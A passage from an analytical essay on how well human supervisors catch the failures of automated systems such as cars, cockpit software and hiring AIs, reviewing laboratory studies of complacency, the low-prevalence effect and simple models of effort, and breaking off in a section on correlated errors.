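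Which count matters depends on how much harm a failure does. In this model, a failed project just earns nothing. That may be reasonable for a draft that someone throws away. But a car crash does far more harm than a wasted trip, and two safe trips don't make up for it, so the failure rate is the better measure for cars.

### An experiment with recruiters

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) models a recruiter who sees an AI's assessment of a job candidate and can either follow it or make a fixed effort to find out the truth. As the AI improves, the recruiter's accuracy itself falls and then rises. He is always right if the AI is useless, because he always makes the effort, and also if it is perfect, because he always follows it. With anything in between, he sometimes follows bad advice because it looks convincing enough.

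This result depends largely on the assumption that a person who makes an effort always gets the right answer. Relying on an imperfect machine can only make such a person less accurate. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and expects the U-shaped accuracy curve to become J-shaped if people sometimes make mistakes even when they try.

He also tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications by the candidates' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international survey of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They knew how accurate their AI was, and the first 12 applications were for practice. On the other 32, recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI and scored better on average.

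The evidence for better decisions is weak, though. When Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions, the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. It was significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the regression results that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI, 74.4% with the stronger one and 72.3% with no AI. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also points out that one group read that the stronger AI had been performing "very well" and the other that the weaker one had been performing "well", which might have affected how much they relied on it.

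By these figures, the AI's error rate fell from 25% to 15% while the combined error rate rose from 24.6% to 25.6%. A one-point rise is far too small to establish a valley, especially since the experiment compared only two levels of imperfect AI. But the combined rate shows no sign of the improvement one would expect from removing two-fifths of the AI's errors.

### When to remove the supervisor

The recruiters with the stronger AI made errors in 25.6% of cases, while the AI alone would have made errors in 15%. They must therefore have overruled correct advice in at least 10.6% of cases, and in more if they caught any of the AI's mistakes. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay more attention.

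The decision is harder if the supervisor does no harm but catches very little. In the invented example with a = 1.5, the driver becomes useless when the software is 13.6 times better, which is also when the system is most dangerous. Removing him then would not increase the risk, but if the original F of 0.0002 was the most the company would accept, the car should not be on the road with or without him. The company would have to improve the supervision or keep the car off public roads until the software was another 3.7 times better.

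With a = 0.5, the driver still catches 80% of the failures after the hundredfold improvement. Removing him would raise F fivefold, from 0.00002 to 0.0001. The car would still be twice as safe as the original supervised one, so a company that compared only those two could justify letting it drive alone. But with the driver, the improved car is ten times as safe as the original, and the company would not know how much safety it was giving up unless it had measured m.

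Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI consistently rises sharply as its errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A firm may then rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, even if a person and an AI together would give the best results. It may also put off adopting a better AI, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

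Using worse automation on purpose improves safety only if the better version would put the system in the valley. In the example with a = 1.5, the original software is safer than a version 10 times better, but a version 100 times better is safer than both. Developers who can test privately may therefore do best to keep the intermediate versions off the road. They would need to know that a is above 1, because with a = 0.5 the same policy would leave people using a more dangerous car for no benefit.

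## What experiments show about catching rarer failures

To know whether better software would raise total risk, a developer needs a value for the response exponent, a. This is hard to measure on the road because nobody counts the failures that drivers correct. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the machine fails and can count every miss. Researchers have run such experiments since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated cockpits, and vision scientists have studied how people search pictures for rare targets. The exponents calculated from their results are mostly below 1, but they come from failures far more frequent than those of any machine in service.

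### Watching gauges in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults fly a simple computer simulation, steering with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, software watched four gauges for a malfunction, in which a pointer drifted off centre. This happened 16 times every ten minutes. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the gauge reset itself. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on and nothing alerted the participant, who had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

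The experiment lasted two hours, spread over four sessions. Until the last 20 minutes, the software's reliability stayed constant for some participants. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for half of them and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For everyone else, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. In the last 20 minutes, the software caught no malfunctions.

In the first ten minutes, both groups caught roughly the same share of the software's failures. After that, the people whose software kept changing were soon catching more than 80%, while those with constant software stayed at a low level. When the software stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but never caught up. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who keep meeting a thing in the same form commit early to a fixed view of it, which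 software that keeps changing would prevent.

Within the constant group, m did not differ significantly between software that caught 14 malfunctions and software that caught 9. The better software failed 2 times in ten minutes and the worse one 7 times, so λ was 3.5 times lower. Taken at face value, these results mean that a was close to 0 over this range and that the better software made the whole system about 3.5 times better. But the experiment divided 24 people among four conditions, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Few drivers would call even the better software reliable, since it failed at a rate of 12 times an hour.

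The instructions may also have caused some of the misses. Participants were told that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also to focus on steering and fuel. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a further experiment in which people only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and the software's reliability had no effect. Misses in this simulation therefore depended on having another task, as drivers with phones and pilots with radio calls do. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of this research, cites an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most frequent reason for that failure was distraction by another task.

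Researchers usually call the poor detection in the constant group *complacency*, which means checking automation less than its failures warrant. A low detection rate does not prove complacency, however. A person with three tasks has to neglect something, and the gauges may have been the right thing to neglect. To show complacency, an experimenter would need to know how often a sensible person would have checked the gauges.

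### Machines that hardly ever fail

An autopilot fails much less often than software that misses one malfunction in eight, so later experiments made failures much rarer. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had people monitor an automated system for a single failure. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) list this among studies in which people monitored a highly reliable system badly.

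Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. The researchers also tested whether people would catch a single failure over three sessions, and monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. It was poorest on the displays that demanded the most thought.

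Their participants trusted the system more when it was more reliable, and monitored it less well. In the dissertation on this work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse monitors overall. This fits the idea that reliability increases trust, which reduces checking. But a correlation across people can't establish that order, because people who check less also see fewer failures and so have less reason to lose trust.

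These results suggest that a is above 0 once machines become very reliable, even if it was near 0 in the gauge experiment. But an experiment with one failure per person gives only a very rough estimate of m. If 10 of 20 people miss their failure, the best estimate is 50%, though the true value could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Repeating the test on the same people does not help much, because anyone who has just seen the machine fail will expect it to fail again.

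Rare failures also tend to come after a long wait, and people detect less the longer they watch. Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from studies of this *vigilance decline*. The trade site Electronics360 describes an experiment in which people sat through a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car and watched for hazards that the car could not detect, such as vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% during the drive, and most of them failed to notice such hazards. The decline happened within a single drive, so it did not require months of reliable service. It also means that m depends on how long the person has been watching as well as on λ. A break might restore a tired driver's attention, but he would still remember that the car hardly ever fails.

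A supervisor may also need to notice that the machine has become less reliable, for example after a faulty update. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which 60 people monitored a decision aid whose reliability could drop by 5% or 10% without warning. People were less likely to report a small drop if the aid started at 90% reliability than if it started at 75%. After 80 or 100 decisions, the drop still had to be larger for the aid that started at 90% before half of them reported a problem.

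People were slower to report the change in the better aid, which is a safety problem because the same drop in reliability increases its errors by a larger proportion. A five-point drop increases the better aid's errors by half (from 10% to 15%) but the worse aid's by only a fifth (from 25% to 30%). People may have been slower partly because the better aid makes only 10 or 15 errors in 100 decisions, which gives them little to learn from. If so, drops in reliability will become harder to notice as machines improve, however carefully people watch.

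### Rare targets in pictures

In visual search experiments, people look at one picture after another and report whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Prevalence* is the share of pictures that contain a target. It corresponds to λ if each picture stands for a case that a machine has handled and each target stands for an error for the supervisor to find.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is now known as the *prevalence effect*. When prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The response exponent is the logarithm of the rise in misses divided by the logarithm of the fall in prevalence:

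a = ln(30/7) / ln(50/1) ≈ 0.37.

When 50% of pictures contained a target, people missed 35 targets per 1,000 pictures. When 1% did, they missed 3, an almost twelvefold drop. The drop would have been fiftyfold if people had still missed only 7% of targets, so the prevalence effect reduced the factor of improvement by about three-quarters but did not reverse the improvement.

The cause of this effect is fairly well understood. Signal detection theory separates a person's *sensitivity*, how well they can tell targets from harmless items, from their *criterion*, how much evidence they want before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not change reliably.

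A numerical example shows why they might. Suppose each item gives the observer a score that varies around 0 for harmless items and around d for targets, with a standard deviation of 1. If p is the prevalence, the threshold that leads to the fewest errors is

k = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d.

With d = 3 and a prevalence of p = 0.5, the observer makes the fewest errors at a threshold of 1.5, where he misses 6.7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 6.7% of harmless items. If prevalence falls to 1% and he keeps the same threshold, he will make about 7 misses and 661 false alarms in 10,000 items. The threshold that minimizes total errors is now 3.03, which gives 51 misses and 12 false alarms. At that threshold he misses about half of the 100 targets, more than the 30% missed in the 2005 experiment.

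Whether raising the threshold is a mistake depends on how bad each kind of error is. The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold at 1% prevalence goes back to 1.5. A baggage screener or a driver probably should not raise the threshold nearly as much as someone who only wants a high score. But a higher threshold also reduces false alarms, which lead to needless interventions and so add to h, the rate of harm that the supervisor causes.

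Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. They suggest that the effect may therefore be smaller in jobs where people seldom learn the outcome than it is in the laboratory. A clerk who reviews an AI's loan decisions may be in that position. A driver supervising an automated car gets something like constant feedback, because he sees at every junction the car crosses safely that he didn't need to brake. In one road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, people became less inclined to report rare hazards only if they received feedback.

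Their average may also be too high because small studies that found no effect may have tended to go unpublished. That would explain why small studies reported larger shifts than big ones. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others did not report enough data. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but its size is less certain.

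Some of the misses happen because people get used to answering "no" and press the key before they have finished thinking. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the participants caught many of these mistakes. That suggests an easy remedy for work like baggage screening, where the bag can wait a moment, but not for driving, where someone who fails to brake for a red light can't go back and correct the mistake.

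Practice and training do not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the effect among expert mammographers at work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among those affected and describes the effect as stubborn.

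### Rare kinds of target

Very rare targets can give a higher exponent. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in baggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

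The miss rate rose about ninefold, from 8% for the common items to 73% for the rare ones. If the two groups had frequencies of exactly 1% and 0.15%, a would be 1.17, and players would have missed slightly more rare items in total than common ones. The real gap in frequency must have been wider than that, so a was lower than 1.17, and it was below 1 if the gap was more than about ninefold.

However, total misses can rise over part of the range as an item becomes rarer, even if the average exponent is below 1. Mitroff and Biggs found that detection fell with the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency added about the same number of percentage points to its miss rate. If players miss an item 8% of the time, halving its frequency increases total misses when the miss rate rises by more than 8 points. The miss rate was 65 points higher for the rare items than for the common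 ones, so each halving added more than 8 points unless the common items were at least about 280 times as frequent. If the logarithmic curve holds across the whole range, total misses would probably rise at first as an item became rarer, and then fall.

This is the best laboratory hint of a valley, but the rare items were different objects from the common ones and may have been harder to recognise. Players also had less practice at finding them, and were still finding other things. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Mitroff as saying that searchers gave less priority to items that very rarely appeared. Koopman expects drivers to do the same with the car functions they learn to trust. A developer who averages m over all kinds of failure might not notice a steep rise in m for one kind.

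### Why joint performance can still improve

These experiments measure what share of failures people catch. Others measure how well the person and machine perform together, and their results look more encouraging. According to Onnasch and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 22 studies and found that joint performance rises steadily with the automation's reliability. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse than with no automation.

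The two kinds of result are compatible as long as a is below 1. Onnasch and colleagues measured both in one experiment, using an updated version of the same cockpit simulation. They gave 52 engineering students an alarm for the gauges and gave 13 others no alarm. Each of the three ten-minute blocks again had 16 malfunctions, and the alarm failed to signal between 1 and 5 of them, depending on the group.

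The students with the worst alarm caught 75% of its failures, and those with the best alarm caught 51%. The last column below is the alarm's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the students missed.

| Alarm reliability | Alarm failures per 16 malfunctions | Share missed by students (m) | Malfunctions missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 25% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 4 | 29% | 7.4% |
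| 87.5% | 2 | 42% | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 49% | 3.0% |

The best alarm failed a fifth as often as the worst, and m almost doubled, which gives an exponent of about 0.41. Malfunctions that got past both alarm and student therefore became 2.6 times rarer instead of five times. The exponent is close to the 0.37 from visual search, but the agreement deserves little weight because the differences in m were not statistically significant and the figure for the best alarm rests on only 39 alarm failures, 20 of which were caught by the 13 students.

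The exponent a may also have been rising. By the third block, the four groups no longer differed significantly in the share of malfunctions that the student and alarm together caught. If the groups had become equal, a better alarm would have brought no gain and the exponent would have been close to 1. With 13 people in each group, the data can't distinguish that from a modest real advantage for the better alarms.

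The researchers also tracked the students' eyes. Those with the two best alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges. Those with the worst alarm looked at them more and more, as much as people who had no alarm, and their steering lost its early advantage. An unreliable machine can keep its supervisor attentive, but staying attentive takes effort, and his other work may suffer.

When Onnasch and colleagues asked students how reliable their alarm was, those with the two best alarms underestimated it. Students with the 93.75% alarm put it at 87% on average. They seem to have known that it failed fairly often and still found it worthwhile to look elsewhere. So they did not miss more failures for the same reason as Qi and Wang's worker, who overrates the AI when a better one leaves him with fewer successes.

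*Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) tested 45 people in a similar simulation with automation that was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable. Steering was more accurate when the automation was more reliable and when it did more of the work. After repeated failures, people tended to say they would prefer less automation. But only the steering automation failed, and an indicator on the screen announced each failure, so the experiment does not show whether people would have noticed an unannounced failure of the 99% version.

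### The dispute over higher degrees of automation

Automation can also improve by doing more of the task, which researchers call a higher *degree of automation*. It may point out a problem, recommend a response, or carry out the response itself. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

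Endsley's explanation is that people who only supervise are "out of the loop". In a 1997 paper quoted by Gawron, Kaber and Endsley say such people fail to notice changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of the situation and lose their manual skills. They proposed intermediate levels of automation, where the person still does part of the work. Endsley's automation conundrum extends the concern about how much a machine does to include how reliable it is.

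Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies outside simple laboratory tasks. They looked for it in studies of professional operators in a simulated nuclear control room and did not find it. A real control room has a crew, procedures and many sources of information, so its operators may stay involved even when a machine carries out a step for them.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation in the study and to the way it measured operators' awareness of the situation, and noted that it did not measure routine performance. They also thought it might have had too few participants to detect the effect. Their objections are fair, and studies with professional crews are nearly always small. But the lumberjack effect remains unproven in control rooms, because a weak test that finds no effect is not evidence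 for it.

Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued that researchers lack an adequate definition of "automation failure". Failures in laboratory experiments are mostly simple malfunctions, such as an alarm that doesn't sound. In real accidents, a machine may work as designed but act on bad data, or its operators may misunderstand what it is doing. One response is that the cause hardly matters at first, because the operator has to bring the plant or aircraft under control before working out what went wrong.

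That is reasonable advice for an operator, but the objection still matters for anyone who wants to measure m. In the gauge experiments the right response is always to press a key, so almost every miss is a failure to notice. The crew at Amsterdam had noticed their faulty altimeter but misjudged what it was affecting. We can learn little from gauge experiments about how often people misjudge a fault they have noticed, or whether this becomes more common as machines improve.

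The dispute also affects how to interpret the response exponent. New versions of a product often both do more and fail less. If a car's new software handles junctions for the first time and fails half as often on motorways, either one could explain a change in m. An exponent that a company calculates from successive versions will therefore mix the two effects, whereas most laboratory exponents come from varying reliability alone.

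### From failures every few minutes to failures every few years

The share of failures that people miss, m, can't keep rising with an exponent of 0.41 as failures become rarer, because pilots and drivers sometimes catch failures they have never met before. The best alarm in Onnasch and colleagues' experiment failed six times an hour, which is 6,000 times as often as a car that fails once in a thousand hours. With that exponent, m would reach 1 when failures were about six times rarer than the alarm's, or roughly one an hour, and nobody would ever catch a rarer failure.

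The curve must therefore flatten somewhere. If m levels off at 0.6, the supervisor of a very reliable machine still prevents two failures in five, but if it levels off at 0.99, he prevents only one in a hundred. In either case, F falls in proportion to λ after that, so the long-run benefit of better automation is fairly certain, but the value of keeping the supervisor is not. The experiments do not show where the curve flattens. Even in visual search, Caruso and colleagues found few studies with a prevalence below 1%.

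Laboratory conditions could make m too high or too low. Participants in the gauge experiments had other tasks to attend to, and missing a failure did them no harm. A driver's own life is at risk, so he may look up more often. But participants usually know that the machine will fail at some point, because the experimenter tells them or they can guess why they are there. A driver has no such warning after two uneventful years. It is hard to say which influence is stronger.

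Using students as subjects is probably less of a problem than it seems. In an experiment Gawron describes, students could choose whether to let an automated system sort characters for them, and no fewer of them used it after it had failed. When the researcher repeated the test with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Professionals have training and procedures that students lack, but these may help more with understanding and responding to a failure than with noticing it.

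Short sessions can show how attention fades within an hour, and Bailey and Scerbo's three sessions show that monitoring can also get worse from one session to the next. But short sessions can't show what happens over years, when a supervisor's skills fade and he may forget what a failure looks like. If failures happen once per thousand hours, an experimenter would have to observe 20 people for a total of 20,000 hours for each to encounter one failure on average. Ten thousand cars on the road accumulate that much driving in two hours, but no one knows when each failure happened.

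## Attention as a cost the supervisor weighs

A driver who looks at the road less after two years without an automation failure may be careless, or he may have noticed that looking seldom helps. In the simulated cockpit, where each failure stayed visible for ten seconds, someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would miss half the failures. Glancing that often could still be right if looking more often ruined his steering.

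The human factors researchers Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators can be judged complacent only by comparing how often they check with the best rate of checking. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a page by an aviation consultancy, quotes their objection that the word "complacency" is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the system's design.

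In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to work out the best rate of monitoring. Their model assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. They found that the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to published data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more costly way but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse as the automation keeps working.

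In the model, the machine's reliability surprisingly doesn't affect the best rate of checking, even though a more reliable machine gives the person less to find. The best rate does change if the loss from missed failures depends on how often failures happen.

### A small model of effort

The following model is an illustration and is not fitted to data. A supervisor chooses how much effort, e, to put into each hour of watching. Each unit of effort costs him c, in fatigue or in other things he could have done, and each missed failure costs him L. With no effort he misses everything, and each extra unit removes the same proportion of the remaining misses, so m = exp(−k × e), where k is the effectiveness of effort. His expected cost per hour is

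λ × L × exp(−k × e) + c × e.

He should add effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves. This happens when k × λ × L × exp(−k × e) = c, which gives

m = c/(k × λ × L)

F = λ × m = c/(k × L).

F, the rate at which failures get past the supervisor, does not depend on the machine's failure rate λ, so the response exponent is exactly 1. Extra attention is worth more when F is higher, so the supervisor stops adding effort at the same F whether the machine fails often and he catches nearly everything, or it fails rarely and he catches little.

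The table uses the car from the earlier example, which fails once every 100 hours and whose driver misses 2% of the failures. It sets k to 1.

| Hours between failures | Effort | Share missed (m) | Missed failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 2% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 20% | 200 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

In the first three rows, the driver benefits from the better software only because he can relax. His effort falls to zero, while his expected loss from missed failures stays the same. After that he has no effort left to withdraw, so F equals λ and further improvements make the car safer.

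If failures become ten times rarer, a company that wants the supervisor to keep missing only 2% of failures must make the penalty for a miss ten times as large. This fits Bastani and Cachon's finding about the pay needed to keep people checking.

The result that F is constant depends on how we assume effort reduces misses. Suppose instead that m = 1/(1 + k × e), so that each extra unit of effort removes a smaller proportion of the remaining misses than the one before. The best choice is then m = √(c/(k × λ × L)), which gives an exponent of 0.5, and better automation makes the system safer. The laboratory exponents of about 0.4 are closer to this version.

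Total risk can also jump. If one fixed effort catches every failure, a sensible supervisor makes that effort as long as the expected loss outweighs it, and then stops completely. When he stops, F jumps from zero to λ, then declines. Dell'Acqua's theoretical recruiter faces this kind of all-or-nothing choice, so his accuracy falls before it recovers. Qi and Wang's worker gives up more by reviewing as the AI improves, because he could spend the time on another project that is now more likely to succeed.

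### Who bears the loss, and what he believes

The supervisor in the model bears the whole loss from a miss. A clerk who reviews loans for a fixed wage may lose very little when a bad loan goes through. If he bears only a tenth of the loss, F is ten times as high, as long as he still makes some effort. He also stops checking altogether at a machine failure rate ten times as high as the rate at which someone bearing the full loss would stop. A driver has more at stake than the clerk, but he doesn't bear the whole loss if he hits a pedestrian.

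The supervisor may also be wrong about the failure rate λ. If he thinks failures are half as common as they are, he misses twice as many as he would if he knew the true rate. Dell'Acqua proves that, in his model, people who make the opposite error and underrate the AI make better decisions because they check more. They never overrule the AI wrongly in that model, but people with poor judgement might.

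Even a careful supervisor will often misjudge the failure rate λ when failures are rare. If a car fails once every 100 hours on average, 37% of drivers will see no failure in their first 100 hours, and 26% will see two or more. Drivers who see none have some reason to think the car is more reliable than it is. Underestimating the rate adds more missed failures than overestimating it prevents. Suppose half of drivers think failures are half as common as they are, and the other half think they are twice as common. Those who underestimate the rate miss twice as many failures as they would with the correct rate, and those who overestimate it miss half as many, so the average number of missed failures is 25% too high.

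In *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, Innes-Jones proposes replacing the word "complacency" with two questions: whether people perceived the risk, and whether they tolerated it. In the model, the first is about the supervisor's estimate of λ, and the second is about how he weighs c against L. Accurate failure statistics could help a supervisor who has misjudged the risk, but they won't change the behaviour of one who knows the risk and accepts it.

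Aerossurance describes how a group of British railway workers misjudged a risk in 2015. They had walked back from a work site without incident while trains were running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. The second walk ended in a near miss. No automation was involved, but a driver who relaxes after a few uneventful trips is reasoning the same way.

Some evidence suggests that perceived risk affects how people use automated cars. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025), 16 people drove a simulated car and switched its automation on or off as they liked. The automation never failed, but they did not know it wouldn't. For most of them, the choice depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Mental workload mattered for only one person, probably because nobody had a second task. The experiment shows when people hand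 over control, not how closely they watch afterwards.

Limited attention can affect how well a supervisor prepares as well as how closely he watches. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who plan for different situations but can process only a limited amount of information. They are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable and the best response is unrelated to what they normally do. Both conditions apply to a driver who has let the car drive itself for months and suddenly has to steer out of a skid. He may respond badly even if he notices the skid at once.

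### Choosing a less accurate AI

If better automation makes people work less, an employer might prefer worse automation. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) work out when this is true in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a firm choosing a project can use both an AI and a worker. The AI finds the firm's best project with probability E. The worker decides how hard to look before anyone knows whether the AI has succeeded, and needs more effort to have a higher chance of success.

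If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort is wasted whenever the AI finds an answer. A better AI therefore makes him work less. With a simple cost function that Athey and colleagues use as an example, his chance of success is 1 − E, the same as the AI's chance of failure. If λ is that chance of failure, m is 1 − λ, and the probability that both fail is

F = λ × (1 − λ).

When the AI fails 80% of the time, 16% of cases are solved by neither the AI nor the worker. That share rises to 25% when the AI fails 50% of the time, and falls back to 16% when it fails 20% of the time. In this example, improvements to the AI are harmful until it succeeds half the time, assuming the worker wants the same project as the firm.

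Improvements to the AI hurt the firm over a smaller range of success rates if the worker prefers a different project from the firm. Suppose the project he would pick is worth 80% as much to the firm as the one it prefers. Improvements then hurt the firm only until the AI succeeds 37.5% of the time, though the firm would still do better with no AI unless the AI succeeded more than 75% of the time. If the worker's aims differ enough from the firm's, or his effort hardly responds to the AI's quality, a better AI always helps the firm.

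The firm can also give the worker the final say. He then works harder, because he gets his own preferred project whenever he finds it, but the firm has to accept his preferences. Athey and colleagues find cases where the firm gains from an "antagonistic AI", which is biased towards projects the worker dislikes, because he works harder to avoid them.

These results are theoretical, and the basic model assumes that the AI reports when it has found no answer. The worker is useful if he has an answer ready in those cases, and he never has to notice that the AI is wrong. The incentive to relax may be similar when the AI gives a wrong answer without warning, but the calculation does not directly apply to that case.

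### How hard the recruiters worked

Dell'Acqua's experiment gave only weak evidence that recruiters decide better with a less accurate AI, but he also recorded how they worked. He paid each recruiter for an hour at their own rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Recruiters saw whether each answer was right for the 12 practice applications, but not for the 32 that counted.

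Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application with no AI, about 19 with the 85% AI, and about 30 with the 75% AI. Collins is more optimistic about the time and effort results than about the difference in accuracy.

The drop from 30 seconds to 19 fits the effort model. But the model also predicts that people with no AI work hardest, and they spent 10 seconds less than those with the weaker AI. This may be because weighing advice that is often wrong takes time. The groups did not differ reliably in how many clicks they used to open parts of an application, so the extra time apparently did not go into gathering more information.

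Recruiters followed the 75% AI in about 53% of cases and the 85% AI in about 74%. Combining these shares with the recruiters' accuracy gives a rough estimate of m, the miss probability. Per 100 applications, recruiters with the 75% AI must have corrected almost 24 of its 25 errors and overruled 23 correct recommendations, which would put m at about 5%. Recruiters with the 85% AI must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overruled 18 correct recommendations, which would put m at about 48%.

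That would be a far steeper rise than in the effort model, and it is hard to believe. Recruiters without AI were wrong about 28% of applicants, so they could hardly have spotted 95% of an AI's errors. Changing any of the inputs by a few points would also change the result considerably. The direction fits the theory, but the estimate is too unreliable to use as a measurement.

A third group had an AI that was practically always right, and was told it had been correct in more than 99% of cases. These recruiters still overruled it about 15% of the time, which lowered their accuracy and therefore their bonus. A person who only weighed effort against reward would have followed it every time. More experienced recruiters gained less from this AI than others, but they accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI.

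According to the HBS AI Institute's 2026 article *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which still relies on the 2022 working paper, the recruiters with the weaker AI learned its weaknesses and improved. The accuracy results do not clearly show this. Their accuracy lead over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the main task and 3.1 in the second. The whole task also took most people less than half an hour, so it provides little evidence about how effort changes over months of work with the same AI.

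### When the machine is the better judge

Checking the machine's work is worth the effort only if it can give the supervisor a good reason to disagree. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of scans, an AI is right about 95%, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 14 of every 100 scans, and the AI will be right on 9.5 of those and the doctor on 4.5. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the doctor knows nothing else about the case, he should accept the AI's answer every time. He will then miss all of its errors, however carefully he examines the scans. He can help only if he knows in which cases his own judgement is especially reliable, or if wrongly overruling the AI does much less harm than wrongly accepting its answer.

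In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to quantify how much a person still contributes to the outcome. The person's share of responsibility is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the automation has registered and decided, divided by the total uncertainty. If the automation's output determines the outcome, the share is zero.

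Suppose a system chooses between two equally likely options, and a person follows its recommendation 90% of the time. The person's share of the influence is about 47%. If they follow it 99% of the time, their share is about 8%. The measure doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so someone who overruled one recommendation in ten at random would also score about 47%.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to autonomous weapons, where governments promise to keep a human in control. They find that the person's share is often low even when he performs major functions, and conclude that broad policies of keeping humans "in the loop" are misleading. An operator may have full authority to stop an attack but no independent information about the target, so he is formally responsible for a decision he can do little to influence.

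The model assumes that conditions stay stable and that we know how good both the person and the automation are. These assumptions are hard to meet for a new weapon or car. If a score is low because the person lacks independent information, telling him to concentrate harder won't raise it much. He would need something like another sensor or a second source of intelligence about the target.

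## Failures that are hard for both machine and person

The doctor and the AI in the last example made their errors independently. In practice that is unlikely, because faint tumours are harder for both to see. So the failures a machine makes tend to be the ones its supervisor is worst at catching, even if he is alert and doesn't trust the machine at all.

### Why the averages cannot be multiplied

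Suppose 90 of every 100 tumours are easy to see and 10 are hard. A machine and a doctor examine the scans separately, and each misses 2% of the easy tumours and 50% of the hard ones, or 6.8% overall. The tumours that both miss are 0.04% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, or 2.5% of all tumours. This is more than five times the 0.46% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

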